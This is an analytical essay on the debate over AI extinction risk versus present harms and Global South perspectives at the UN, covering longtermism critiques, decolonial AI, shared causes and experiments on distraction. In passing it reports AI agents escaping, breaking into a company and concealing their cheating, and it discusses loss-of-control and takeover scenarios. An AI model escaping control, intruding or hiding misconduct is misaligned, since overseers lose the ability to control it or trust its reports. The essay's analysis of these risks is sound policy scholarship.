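An idea's origin can still suggest where to look for doubtful assumptions. One of Bostrom's types of existential disaster is the "crunch", in which human life continues but humanity permanently loses the chance to develop into "posthumanity", a society of technologically enhanced beings. A world of ten billion healthy and free people who could never become posthuman would therefore count as a disaster, even though many people would be glad to live there. Someone who fears extinction can reject this part of the theory and keep the rest.

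Gebru and Torres also group together people who disagree about nearly everything that matters for policy. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an article for a magazine close to effective altruism, gives the example of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the rationalist community, and the technology investor Marc Andreessen. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects AI to kill everyone, whereas Andreessen thinks delay will kill people AI could have saved. Brennan grants that the label identifies assumptions both men share, such as that AI will be enormously important for the future, but objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all.

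The more serious objection is to what longtermism could justify. In a passage Brennan quotes, Torres argues that for a longtermist the worst part of an AI apocalypse would be the "nonbirth of trillions and trillions of future people" rather than the deaths of the eight billion now alive.

Suppose a government can pay either for a vaccine that will certainly save one million people or for a research project that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. If only the eight billion people alive count, the project saves eight lives in expectation, and the vaccine is far better. Now suppose that, if humanity survives, ten quadrillion people (a one followed by 16 zeros) will live in the future, and that each of their lives counts as much as one today:

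10,000,000,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 10,000,000

The project now looks ten times as good as the vaccine, so the government should let a million people die. The answer changed because of a guess about how many people will live in the distant future, not because anyone learned something new about AI or the project. Nobody could measure whether the project lowered the risk by one in a billion.

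Brennan replies that philosophers generally regard such results as paradoxes to solve, and that no significant number of people have reorganised their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley concede more. They argue for greater efforts to prevent AI disasters, pandemics and nuclear wars, but accept that a prominent longtermist argument "overshoots", because it also implies that people now alive should make extreme sacrifices to lower the risk of extinction. They conclude that democratic governments cannot use the argument to guide policy, and on this point Torres is largely right.

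Shulman and Thornley think ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify that spending. Suppose a treaty would lower the chance of human extinction over the next 30 years by one in 10,000. For a country of 50 million people, it would save 5,000 citizens in expectation, not counting foreigners or people not yet born. If the country can save a life for every $5,000 it spends on mosquito nets, its government should sign the treaty if it costs less than $25 million and buy nets if it costs more. Extinction gets no special priority in this calculation, and a country that still has cheap ways to save lives has good reason to pay less than a rich one.

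The calculation depends on the treaty substantially lowering the risk. If it lowered the risk by only one in ten million, it would save five citizens in expectation and be worth $25,000, which the delegation could easily spend on flights and hotels. Brennan therefore goes too far in saying that the real disagreement with Torres is about facts and that the philosophy "doesn't really enter into it". That is true if AI has a fair chance of killing everyone within decades, as many people who worry about it believe. If the chance is minute, the dispute is almost entirely philosophical, because a government could justify keeping extinction near the top of its list only by counting the quadrillions of people who might live in the future.

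Neither Bengio nor Yi Zeng relied on a calculation of this kind at the Security Council. The critique of longtermism therefore applies to little of what they told the UN, though it does apply to a good deal of academic philosophy.

It would be a mistake for Southern governments to reject concern for future people altogether. Brennan points out that climate change mostly harms people who do not exist yet, and in 2024 the General Assembly attached a Declaration on Future Generations to the Pact for the Future. But the comparison with extinction isn't exact. Someone who will live in Dhaka in 2126 will suffer if the sea floods the city, whereas someone who is never born will not suffer from never being born. A government can therefore consistently protect future victims of climate change while giving no weight to the quadrillions of possible people who would never be born if humanity went extinct.

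### Who decides what counts as a danger

Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) apply the idea of coloniality, the patterns of power that outlast colonial rule, to AI in *Decolonial AI*. Two of them worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and the third at Oxford, so they were criticising institutions they worked in. They compare rich states and technology companies to a "metropole", the centre of an empire, which sets norms that people at the periphery have to live under. They argue that people's values and experience affect which dangers they notice, and that a few rich countries and companies write most of the norms for AI. The norms will therefore tend to miss dangers that other people meet first.

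Mohamed and colleagues cite the Asilomar principles, which AI researchers drew up at a conference in California in 2017. They say the principles concentrated on autonomous weapons and the safety of AGI but did not mention that people in the conflict zones of developing countries are the first to feel such dangers. They overstate how narrow the list was, since it also covered privacy and shared prosperity. The omission is still telling, because a person can oppose autonomous weapons for years while thinking of them mainly as a future threat to places like California.

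Another of their examples fits less well. They write that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, took advantage of weaker data protection in Africa to test its election tools in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017 before using them in the United States and Britain. Kenya's 2017 election came after both the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's first victory, so it cannot have been a test for either. They ask, more convincingly, why the company's conduct caused an international scandal only once it affected Western democracies.

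The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane, in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), compares technology companies more directly with colonial powers. In 2016 Facebook announced that it was mapping the population of most of Africa from satellite images. Birhane objects that the company gave itself the authority to decide what counted as knowledge about the continent, and presented this as help. Aid agencies have since found such maps useful, but that does not answer her objection about who authorised them. She praises a model that a Kenyan researcher and her team built to detect disease in cassava plants, and she does not reject AI, or even Western AI.

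Birhane's best example of a solution that works well in one place but poorly in another comes from medicine. Mammograms have reduced deaths from breast cancer in rich countries. In sub-Saharan Africa, patients are younger, they often reach a doctor when the disease is advanced, and treatment is scarce. A study she cites found that examination by hand would serve women there better.

She also criticises a UN official. At a technology conference in Morocco in 2019, a representative of the Security Council's counter-terrorism directorate spoke about fighting terrorism online but discussed only Islamic groups, according to Zona-M's *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa, part 2* (2020), a blogger's summary of her paper. If software companies build their filters around that description, they may watch Muslims closely and overlook other people who plan attacks.

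Of these scholars, Marie-Therese Png engages most directly with the UN. In *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, she wrote that she had led efforts there to centre Southern interests in policy on autonomous weapons, cybersecurity and AI. In *At the Tensions of South and North* (2022), she named the Secretary-General's digital cooperation office and UNESCO among bodies that had tried to be inclusive but had not found an adequate way to correct imbalances of power. She cites an estimate that 58% of AI policy and governance frameworks come from Europe and North America and 1.4% from Africa.

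She argues that more seats would not be enough because of what she calls the "paradox of participation", in which an institution invites people from every region without changing who controls the money, the agenda and the final decision. She wants people harmed by AI to have authority in deciding what counts as a harm, including harms to data labellers and to communities near mines. The Scientific Panel is a good test of this, because it has balanced regional membership and a Filipino co-chair, yet its first brief was about an American company's agents breaking into another company. The Paraguayan organisation TEDIC makes a similar complaint about the international AI summits that began in Britain in 2023. Its *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective* reports on meetings with more than 500 participants, who concluded that Northern governments and companies had captured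 the summits and that civil society's part in them, especially that of Southern groups, was largely symbolic.

Human rights advocates writing in Just Security focus on vulnerability rather than geography. They want to hear from migrants, disabled people, children and others whom AI affects most, in rich countries as well as poor ones, and they call "AI safety" a distraction unless it prioritises the safety of all groups. They ask policymakers to apply existing UN law, including the two main human rights covenants and the UN's guiding principles for business. They also want companies to be required to consult affected people at every stage from a system's design to its withdrawal.

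These arguments are strongest on questions that local experience can help answer. A Kenyan data labeller knows things about her work that a diplomat in New York does not. Nobody has experienced human extinction, so nobody can claim that kind of authority about it, and a pathogen that could kill everyone would be as deadly in Lagos as in London. The mammogram example therefore applies only partly to extinction. Local conditions affect how much a country should spend on preventing it and which remedies would work there, but not whether the danger is real.

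Some scholarship that focuses on the South also takes catastrophic risk seriously. In *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023), researchers from the Nairobi-based ILINA Program argued that countries such as India and Singapore could be fairly consequential in preventing a global AI catastrophe. One of their reasons is that Southern countries and coalitions have helped shape multilateral rules. They share Bengio's concern, but criticise most work in the field for assuming that the South can only have a marginal role. Png also writes that Southern scholars expand the usual list of dangers. She includes runaway AI on that list and does not call for its removal.

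People in the Global South can also disagree about what counts as a harm. When Kenya introduced a national biometric identity system, enrolment required documents that some ethnic and religious minorities had long struggled to obtain. Birhane warned that the system could leave them stateless. The government considered it a modern public service, but the Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission sued over what they saw as discrimination. A larger say for Kenya at the UN would go to the government these groups sued. Mohamed and colleagues warn that their own theory can reduce people's lives to a contest between the West and the rest, and lead scholars to speak for the oppressed.

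The question of who decides is most serious when rules have to be enforced. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that respect for national sovereignty "is not a legitimate excuse" for failing to act against a major existential risk. Yudkowsky has supported the idea of a treaty that would permit military strikes on countries developing AI, even nuclear-armed ones. European empires also overrode other peoples' independence in the name of humanity, so a former colony has good reason to ask who would give the order. Brennan replies that the moratorium Torres favours would also need some threat of force behind it. Any serious ban probably would, and this makes the choice of enforcer matter more, because Security Council vetoes would protect American and Chinese data centres but not Kenyan ones.

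## The reply that present harms and catastrophic risks share causes

Cecil Abungu, who coordinates the ILINA Program in Nairobi and co-wrote *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?*, argues that if countries like Kenya are too weak to protect themselves once companies have released very capable AI, they should try to influence it while companies are still building it. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024), published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, argues that the South has its own stake in frontier AI.

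Other researchers reply to the critics that the conditions that let a government run a discriminatory welfare system also let a company lose control of an AI agent, so anyone who improves those conditions is working on both problems. The two replies are independent, since Kenya could have a great deal to lose from frontier AI even if biased welfare software and runaway agents shared no causes.

### Abungu's six reasons

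Abungu and colleagues use "highly capable AI" to mean systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, which they expected within five to ten years. They give six reasons why developing countries should worry about such systems.

The first concern is jobs. Countries with little capital have often grown by selling cheap labour, in factories and later in call centres and computer services. If software can do the work for less, Northern companies may move it back to their own countries, and better robots could later have the same effect on factory work. The profits would go mostly to the countries that own the models. This is largely economists' reasoning about what automation would do, and Philippine outsourcing firms were still hiring in 2024. *AI and the Global South* (2026), a paper from the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, also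 concentrates on labour and industry. But it covers AI in general and recommends flexible rules that each country can adapt to its needs.

The next reason is war. Africa had more than 50 conflicts between non-state armed groups in 2017 alone. Autonomous weapons make fighting politically easier because fewer of the attacker's soldiers die. Some scholars expect poor armies and rebels to lack the knowledge and computers for such weapons. Abungu and colleagues reply that foreign powers will supply the weapons, as Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates have reportedly done with drones in Sudan.

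They also fear that AI could make dictatorships more durable. By 1980 about 25 of 45 African countries had lived under one-party or military rule. Soldiers may refuse a dictator's order to fire on a crowd, but a machine under his control has no conscience to stop it. Many of these countries have weak courts and underfunded civil society, and researchers have already reported AI surveillance of journalists and activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe. The paper's claim that later rulers are "infinitely likely" to feel emboldened to copy earlier ones is overstated, since the paper also describes the wave of democratisation that followed.

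The argument about manipulation is weaker. In surveys, people in Brazil, India and South Africa report more trust in AI than people in rich countries do, and adult literacy in sub-Saharan Africa was 66% in 2020, against 89% worldwide. The paper takes these literacy figures from the website of a safari company's foundation, though they are roughly right. But people who say they trust AI are not necessarily easier to fool, and an AI system with detailed information about its users might manipulate graduates too.

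The fifth reason is cultural. Developers train chatbots partly by having people rate their answers, so the model learns to give the kind of answer the raters liked. One study found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo expressed far more secular values than the model before it, and attributed the change to this training. If businesses and governments everywhere adopt such systems, people in the South may have to live with software that defaults to other people's values.

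Abungu and colleagues discuss loss of control last. Like Bengio, they fear that a very capable system could pursue the wrong goal, which it might learn if human raters mistakenly rewarded bad behaviour. The result could be mass death or even extinction. They consider mass deaths from AI particularly unjust in countries that neither built the technology nor gained much from it. They add that extinction would go against the care for future generations found in many Southern traditions.

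This sixth reason depends least on the South's circumstances, because a system that killed everyone would kill rich and poor alike. In most of the paper's other examples, the AI does what its owner wants, and the problem is who owns it. A finance minister could accept all of those examples without thinking about extinction. The paper therefore gives Southern governments good reasons to follow frontier AI closely, but fewer to adopt extinction-risk framing.

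Abungu and colleagues base their recommendations on a pessimistic view of national regulation. People can get round a national block on a website with a virtual private network, and the data centres that run the models are usually abroad. They therefore want governments to appoint expert groups specifically on highly capable AI, address its risks in national and regional policy, and form coalitions to press the leading companies and Western states. They also want Southern researchers and campaigners to apply pressure.

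They wrote that, to their knowledge, no Southern regulator had yet investigated the use of AI. But five months earlier, Brazil's data protection authority had ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' personal data, and Meta had complied. A country with 200 million customers can evidently act alone, but smaller countries need the coalitions. Encode Justice (2025), a youth-led campaign group, suggests they could bargain with their signatures. If the South stays outside an agreement, companies can move risky work to places where the rules do not apply, so the North also has a reason to want the South to sign.

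### Would poor countries suffer first and worst?

*Priorities for Africa*, Tombe and Kilungu's brief for the Stimson Center, says that Africa is more exposed to AI's harms and has limited infrastructure and influence. Climate campaigners often say that the poorest countries suffer "first and worst", and the same may be true of AI. Abungu and colleagues mention weak bargaining power but do not base their argument on weak hospitals or cyber defences. Earlier disasters, though not caused by AI, give some idea of whether those two weaknesses would matter.

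Cyberattacks often reach rich countries first, because they have more worth attacking. In 2021 a ransomware gang stopped the largest fuel pipeline in the eastern United States. The agents that escaped in July 2026 broke into an American company. But a smaller state may find it harder to recover. When ransomware gangs attacked Costa Rica in 2022, they disabled tax and customs systems and then the public health service, and the president declared a national emergency.

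The evidence on disease is mixed. Ebola killed more than 11,000 people between 2014 and 2016, nearly all of them in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, which had very few doctors. The few patients treated in Europe and the United States mostly survived. But in the Covid-19 pandemic, low-income countries had about 9% of the world's people and only 4% of the 14.9 million excess deaths that the World Health Organization estimated for 2020 and 2021. Middle-income countries had 81%. The estimate is uncertain because poor countries record deaths badly. Their young populations also protected them from Covid-19, which mostly killed the old, and an engineered pathogen might not spare the young.

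Bargaining power made the clearest difference in access to Covid vaccines. Rich countries bought most of the early doses, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one African in ten was fully vaccinated. Something similar could happen with a vaccine against an engineered disease, or with the best defensive AI.

Poorer countries could plausibly be hit worst by a catastrophe when survival depends on treatment or repairs that others control. There is much less support for the claim that they would be hit first. Neither claim means much if everyone dies, and a collapse of the world's power grids might even hit richer countries first and worst. About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity. A farmer among them might manage for longer than an office worker in Singapore, unless the farmer relied on imported fertiliser or medicine.

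### Four causes and two failures

The causal reply predates the arguments at the UN. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued that it was a mistake to treat immediate problems, such as privacy and bias, as disconnected from the possibility of AI with broad superhuman abilities. They said that people who worry about the distant future should care about today's research and policies, which could greatly affect what happens later, and that people who work on today's problems could use the first group's forecasts. This argument connects present and future problems over time, since a regulator set up to deal with biased software may still exist when something more dangerous arrives, but it does not show that they have a common cause.

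People who argue that present harms and catastrophic risks share causes usually point to concentrated power, competitive haste, systems that nobody can inspect, and weak liability. It helps to look for them in two failures, the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 and a Dutch scandal over childcare benefits. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a program that scored claims for the risk of fraud or error and treated a lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of higher risk. The program was one part of a system in which officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Some lost their homes, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

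Power was concentrated in both cases. The tax authority could stop a family's payments and demand back years of benefits, and the family could do little to make it reconsider. A few companies decide which frontier AI models to train and how carefully to confine them, though a failure may hurt people who never dealt with those companies. LaForge (2024), in *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance*, reported that 101 of the 109 most important machine-learning models came from the United States, Western Europe or China, and that the American firm Nvidia held as much as 95% of the AI chip market.

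Inspection also failed. Dutch officials had to review the claims that the program marked as risky, but the program did not show why it had marked them. OpenAI's agents concealed their cheating, and developers cannot yet reliably determine a model's goals by examining the billions of numbers that make it up.

Haste and weak liability both discourage companies from testing for safety. Suppose a company could run an extra safety test for $10 million, and the test would remove a 1% chance of an accident that costs other people $5 billion. The expected harm is $50 million, so the test is well worth running for society. But the company gains from it only if it would have to pay for more than a fifth of the damage. Now suppose the test also delays the product by two months, during which a rival would take $100 million of the company's profits. The test then costs the company $110 million, and a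 company that cared only about money would skip it even if it were liable for all the damage. Society would lose almost nothing from the delay, because the rival would make the profits instead.

The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale to a firm that sells fraud-detection software to a welfare ministry. Testing the software for bias costs money, so a competitor that skips the test may win the contract with a lower bid, and people who have just lost their benefits can rarely afford to sue.

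The argument is good up to this point, and it explains why rights campaigners and people who fear extinction often complain about the same companies. But the causes are less alike than their names suggest. The tax authority had no competitor. It hurried because politicians wanted to catch fraudsters, so a treaty to slow the race between AI companies would not have helped the Dutch parents. A state held the power in one case and a company in the other. The Dutch government could also have ordered the authority to show its officials how the program scored each claim, but OpenAI could not comply with a similar order because nobody understands how its models produce their answers.

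Reducing one of the causes can worsen another. If a regulator broke up the largest AI companies, power would be less concentrated, but more companies would be racing. Weak liability is the closest to a single shared cause, since in both cases the people who chose the precautions did not expect to pay for most of the harm.

The way experts classify risks can hide these links. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists the concentration of power and the race between developers among socioeconomic and environmental harms, and puts misaligned AI under a separate heading for the safety of AI systems. Yet it also says that competition makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, which would make the race a cause of the risks under the other heading as well as a harm in itself.

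Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked for common ground in 3,555 research papers, about half from AI ethics and half from AI safety. They found that researchers in both fields worry about transparency, irreproducible research, and inadequate governance, though the two groups could worry about transparency for different reasons. But the AI model they used to sort the papers classified 95.4% as not seriously engaging with the dispute between the fields, and only 59 papers as trying to bridge it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend cooperation on particular problems, and do not claim that the two communities or their values could merge.

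### How smaller harms could add up to a catastrophe

If present harms and catastrophic risks share a cause, one reform could reduce both. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, proposes a closer connection, in which present harms build up into an existential catastrophe.

Most writing on existential risk describes a sudden event. The philosopher Toby Ord says that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society's ability to recover until some event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where individually minor emissions have a large combined effect.

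She illustrates it with an imaginary world in 2040 where AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of all wealth. Convincing fakes have ruined public debate. Governments monitor their citizens, and monitor them more closely when they resist. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and nobody believes official announcements. Governments busy with their own emergencies cannot cooperate, and regional wars spread.

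The scenario improves on a vague claim that everything is connected, because it explains what each present harm contributes to the catastrophe. In it, surveillance and fake news destroy the trust that people would need to recover from a blackout, although they do not kill anyone themselves. Michele Loi, with Müller and Spielkamp, described a similar path from human rights violations to collapse in a paper for AlgorithmWatch.

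The last step is the hardest to believe. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites Covid-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic does show that shocks can travel quickly, but people recovered from it, partly because they could share vaccines and data. Similar connections might also help after a blackout. The scenario ends in global dysfunction, and something more would have to happen to make the damage permanent.

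Kasirzadeh's scenario also depends on a coordinated attack on the power grids of three continents, which would be a catastrophe even in the best-run society. She sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative path less plausible than the sudden one. She may be right, but that partly reflects how little anyone knows about either. She accepts that the idea needs testing and suggests computer simulations of how the disruptions would interact. She also thinks the sudden path needs central control and the slow one needs many watchful regulators, so even her account does not offer a single remedy.

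### Harms that do not match, and the question of priority

Kasirzadeh notes that not all social risks have existential implications. Many of the harms described at the UN have none. Software that misses skin cancer on dark skin can kill patients, but it does not make human extinction more likely. Neither do poor translations into Amharic, sexual deepfakes of a schoolgirl, or very low wages for data labellers. Engineers could completely solve the problem of controlling AI without fixing any of these harms.

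Some catastrophic risks have no present version. As far as the public knows, nobody has died from a pathogen that AI helped design. Concentrated power contributes little to this risk and may even reduce it, because a terrorist has a better chance of misusing a model that thousands of people can copy than one that a single company guards. Fairer welfare decisions would not stop a superintelligence from suddenly seizing control. Present harms and catastrophic risks overlap most in cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and surveillance that keeps dictators in office, which Southern governments and Abungu's paper both emphasise.

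Even if two harms had exactly the same cause, that would not make them equally important. Smoking causes both lung cancer and yellow teeth, which is a strong reason to stop smoking but does not justify a hospital spending as much on teeth as on tumours. How much attention a harm deserves depends on how bad and how likely it is, and on how much anyone can do about it.

When present harms and catastrophic risks share a cause, that affects which policies are worth their cost. Suppose a law would cost $10 million to enforce and would prevent $6 million of harm from discrimination and $6 million of expected harm from catastrophes. A government that counted only one kind of harm would reject the law, but one that counted both would pass it. The best practical argument for cooperation is that there may be many such laws. After passing them, governments would still have to divide the remaining money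 between the two problems, and knowing that the problems share causes would not help with that.

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, suggest that governments manage short- and long-term AI risks as companies manage ordinary risks. They wrote after hundreds of researchers and company heads had signed a one-sentence statement that put extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, and critics had called it a distraction. A chemical company, they point out, has to prevent spills this year and also plan for a future in which its whole business may be unworkable. Competent managers do both, ranking each risk by likelihood and impact and responding in proportion. In a chart they call hypothetical, runaway AI has a low likelihood and a very high impact, while bias is almost certain but has less impact overall.

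Proportion is a better principle than equality, but it doesn't settle how much to spend on each risk. Two experts who accept the chart might put the chance of extinction at one in ten and one in a million, and would then want very different budgets. People using the chart would at least have to say which number they disagree about. Sætra and Danaher accept that a government could consider the extinction risk and decide to tolerate it for now.

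Asked in a 2023 interview about dangers such as biometric surveillance, the physicist Max Tegmark gave a common argument for putting extinction first. Once we are all extinct, he said, "all these other issues cease to even matter". This is true, but malaria would cease to matter too, and the argument doesn't show how much to spend on preventing extinction or malaria.

### When a right becomes a means to safety

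Sætra and Danaher doubt that critics such as the linguist Emily Bender would accept a shared ranking of risks. They quote her as saying that people concerned with existential risk are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms. She sees the first group as powerful latecomers who overlook years of work by AI's critics. Sætra and Danaher also acknowledge that choosing which risks to rank is already a political act.

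A deeper objection to the shared-cause argument is that it can treat a person's rights as a means to someone else's goal. A Dutch mother whose benefits stopped because she was a foreigner had a complaint against the tax authority. If her treatment matters because discrimination erodes trust, and lost trust makes collapse more likely, it matters only as much as it threatens everyone else. Suppose one program wrongs 5,000 members of a quiet minority who will never riot, and another annoys five million voters who might. Someone who cares only about stability should fix the second program first, and might even recommend closer surveillance of the angry voters. On the rights view, the 5,000 have a claim whether or not anyone else is in danger.

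Kasirzadeh does not say that discrimination matters only as a step towards collapse, and the accumulative hypothesis does not imply this, but institutions might misuse the hypothesis. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn of "superficial co-optation", in which people mention the other side's concerns as cover without changing their own methods or priorities.

The evidence so far suggests that people working on AI safety have left such claims out more often than they have absorbed them. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Of the 2,182 they counted as safety research, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. These figures exaggerate the gap, because each paper could have only one label and the definition of AI ethics already included discrimination, so a paper on racist software would almost automatically have been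 labelled ethics. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their definitions were their main design decision.

They also looked at the frameworks in which leading developers say what would make them stop or add safeguards. This evidence does not depend on the sorting. Most of the frameworks cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but have no trigger for discrimination. Nvidia's is an exception, because "unlawful discrimination at scale" leads to a compulsory review by an ethics committee. That review is better than nothing, and it doesn't replace anyone's legal rights. But the words "at scale" show what critics fear, because a person who has suffered unlawful discrimination has a claim even if she is the only victim.

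*Bridging the gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) offers a way for the two sides to cooperate without either absorbing the other. It borrows from law the idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement", in which people support the same policy without having to agree on why. A rights lawyer might want audits of algorithms because her clients deserve an explanation, and someone worried about extinction might want them because auditors could catch a dangerous system early.

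Such an agreement lasts as long as the policy serves both purposes. If researchers showed that welfare software did not affect the risk of catastrophe, the second supporter could reasonably move his money and staff elsewhere, and the lawyer would have to defend the audits without him.

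## Does talk of extinction take attention from present harms?

A rights lawyer who campaigns for audits alongside someone worried about extinction may later lose that person's support. According to the diversion claim, that person already harms her work, because a minister who spends an hour on extinction has an hour less for her clients. AlgorithmWatch and Access Now made this claim in 2024 without showing that any diversion had happened, which was not unusual. *Attention on existential risk from AI*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum around the end of 2023, quotes nine versions of the claim from that summer and autumn. Only one, by Blake Richards and three colleagues in the magazine Noema, explained how diversion would work. They argued that people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it.

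The essay makes a fair reply, although its author works in AI governance and is closer to the people who fear extinction than to their critics. Even if attention is finite, talk of extinction could draw it from subjects unrelated to AI. A warning about extinction could also get a reader interested in AI, and then in present harms such as face-recognition cameras.

### What would count as diversion

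The claim covers at least four kinds of attention, and one can change without the others.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Public concern: people who hear about extinction worry less about present harms | In an experiment, people who read about extinction rate present harms as less serious | Their ratings stay the same or rise |
| Speaking time: UN speakers spend fewer minutes on present harms | Delegations cut what they say about present harms when they start discussing extinction | They say as much as before, or cut other subjects |
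| Wording: UN texts contain less about present harms | Successive drafts lose passages on rights or inequality as passages on catastrophe come in | The passages survive, or negotiators drop them for another reason |
| Money and staff: present harms get fewer resources | A funder or UN office moves grants or posts to extinction risk | Budgets for present harms hold up, or shrink because of general cuts |

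A fall in present harms' share of attention is not enough to show that talk of extinction diverts attention from them. Suppose a UN committee spent 20 minutes on AI in 2022, all of it on discrimination, and 60 minutes in 2026, half on discrimination and half on extinction. Discrimination's share has halved, but it gets ten more minutes than before. A critic could reply that discrimination would have had all 60 minutes without the talk of extinction. The diversion claim depends on that comparison, which nobody can observe directly. This problem arises at the UN because far more delegations talk about AI now than four years ago.

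The essay's author came to think the whole debate about distraction was unimportant, because people who agreed about the risks would stop having it. Agreeing about the risks would settle whether a shift of attention was justified, but people could still disagree about whether one had happened.

### Three experiments on public concern

The best evidence on public concern comes from three experiments with 10,800 people by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. The results appeared in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) in 2025. Hoes and Gilardi recruited different participants for each experiment through Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology. The first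 experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

In each experiment, one group read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A second group read five about AI's immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in quality of writing.

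Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. In the second, they rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In the third, they rated all three.

The extinction headlines did have an effect. On a five-point scale, they raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If concern about extinction displaced other concerns, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time. They changed as follows:

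| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

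A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would probably pass the threshold by luck, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is statistically significant after the adjustment. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms. It narrowly misses significance, but it is the best experimental evidence for the diversion claim. The third experiment was larger and did not reproduce the fall. Its published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall of 0.42 among those participants is unlikely. But half the people in the second experiment were British and nobody in the third was, so the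 results may differ because the headlines affected Britons differently.

The title's "do not distract" is therefore a little stronger than the results support. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi write more carefully that they "do not find consistent evidence" of systematic distraction. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

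The experiments have some limits. Participants read five headlines once, which is very different from reading about extinction for three years. They also rated each risk separately, so they could rate both highly, whereas a government dividing a budget has to spend less on one to spend more on the other. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank the risks, which is closer to a real choice, but their article focuses on the ratings.

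The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concluded from the paper that the diversion claim "simply is not true". Hoes herself told the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. A later research review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), goes about as far as the experiments allow. It treats the finding as evidence against distraction in individuals, and regards the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulation as unknown.

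A related study suggests that warnings of extinction do not hold the public's attention very well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. They report that public concern rises when a message is about nearby harms such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health, and that campaigns built on extinction have not mobilised people for long. They were looking for messages that work and did not test whether one worry displaces another, so this is not a replication.

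Nobody seems to have repeated the Zurich experiments in the Global South, where the results might differ. People in some Southern countries report more trust in AI than people in rich countries do, so they may start with less concern about its present harms. An extinction headline could then be the first bad news about AI that many of them read, and might make them more worried about those harms too.

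Even a perfect global survey would not show what happens at the UN. Diplomats follow instructions from their ministries, and a meeting has a fixed number of hours. An ambassador who is equally worried about surveillance and runaway AI still has to choose between them when meetings on the two are held at the same time. Attention to surveillance could therefore fall without anyone caring less about it. Officials may also keep working on discrimination long after newspaper readers have lost interest. Evidence of what happened at the UN has to come from what governments negotiated there.

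### What governments argued about in 2025

The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue are a good test of whether talk of extinction displaced discussion of present harms, because governments designed both after the warnings of 2023 and had to agree on every line of their terms. If it did, successive drafts of those terms should show it.

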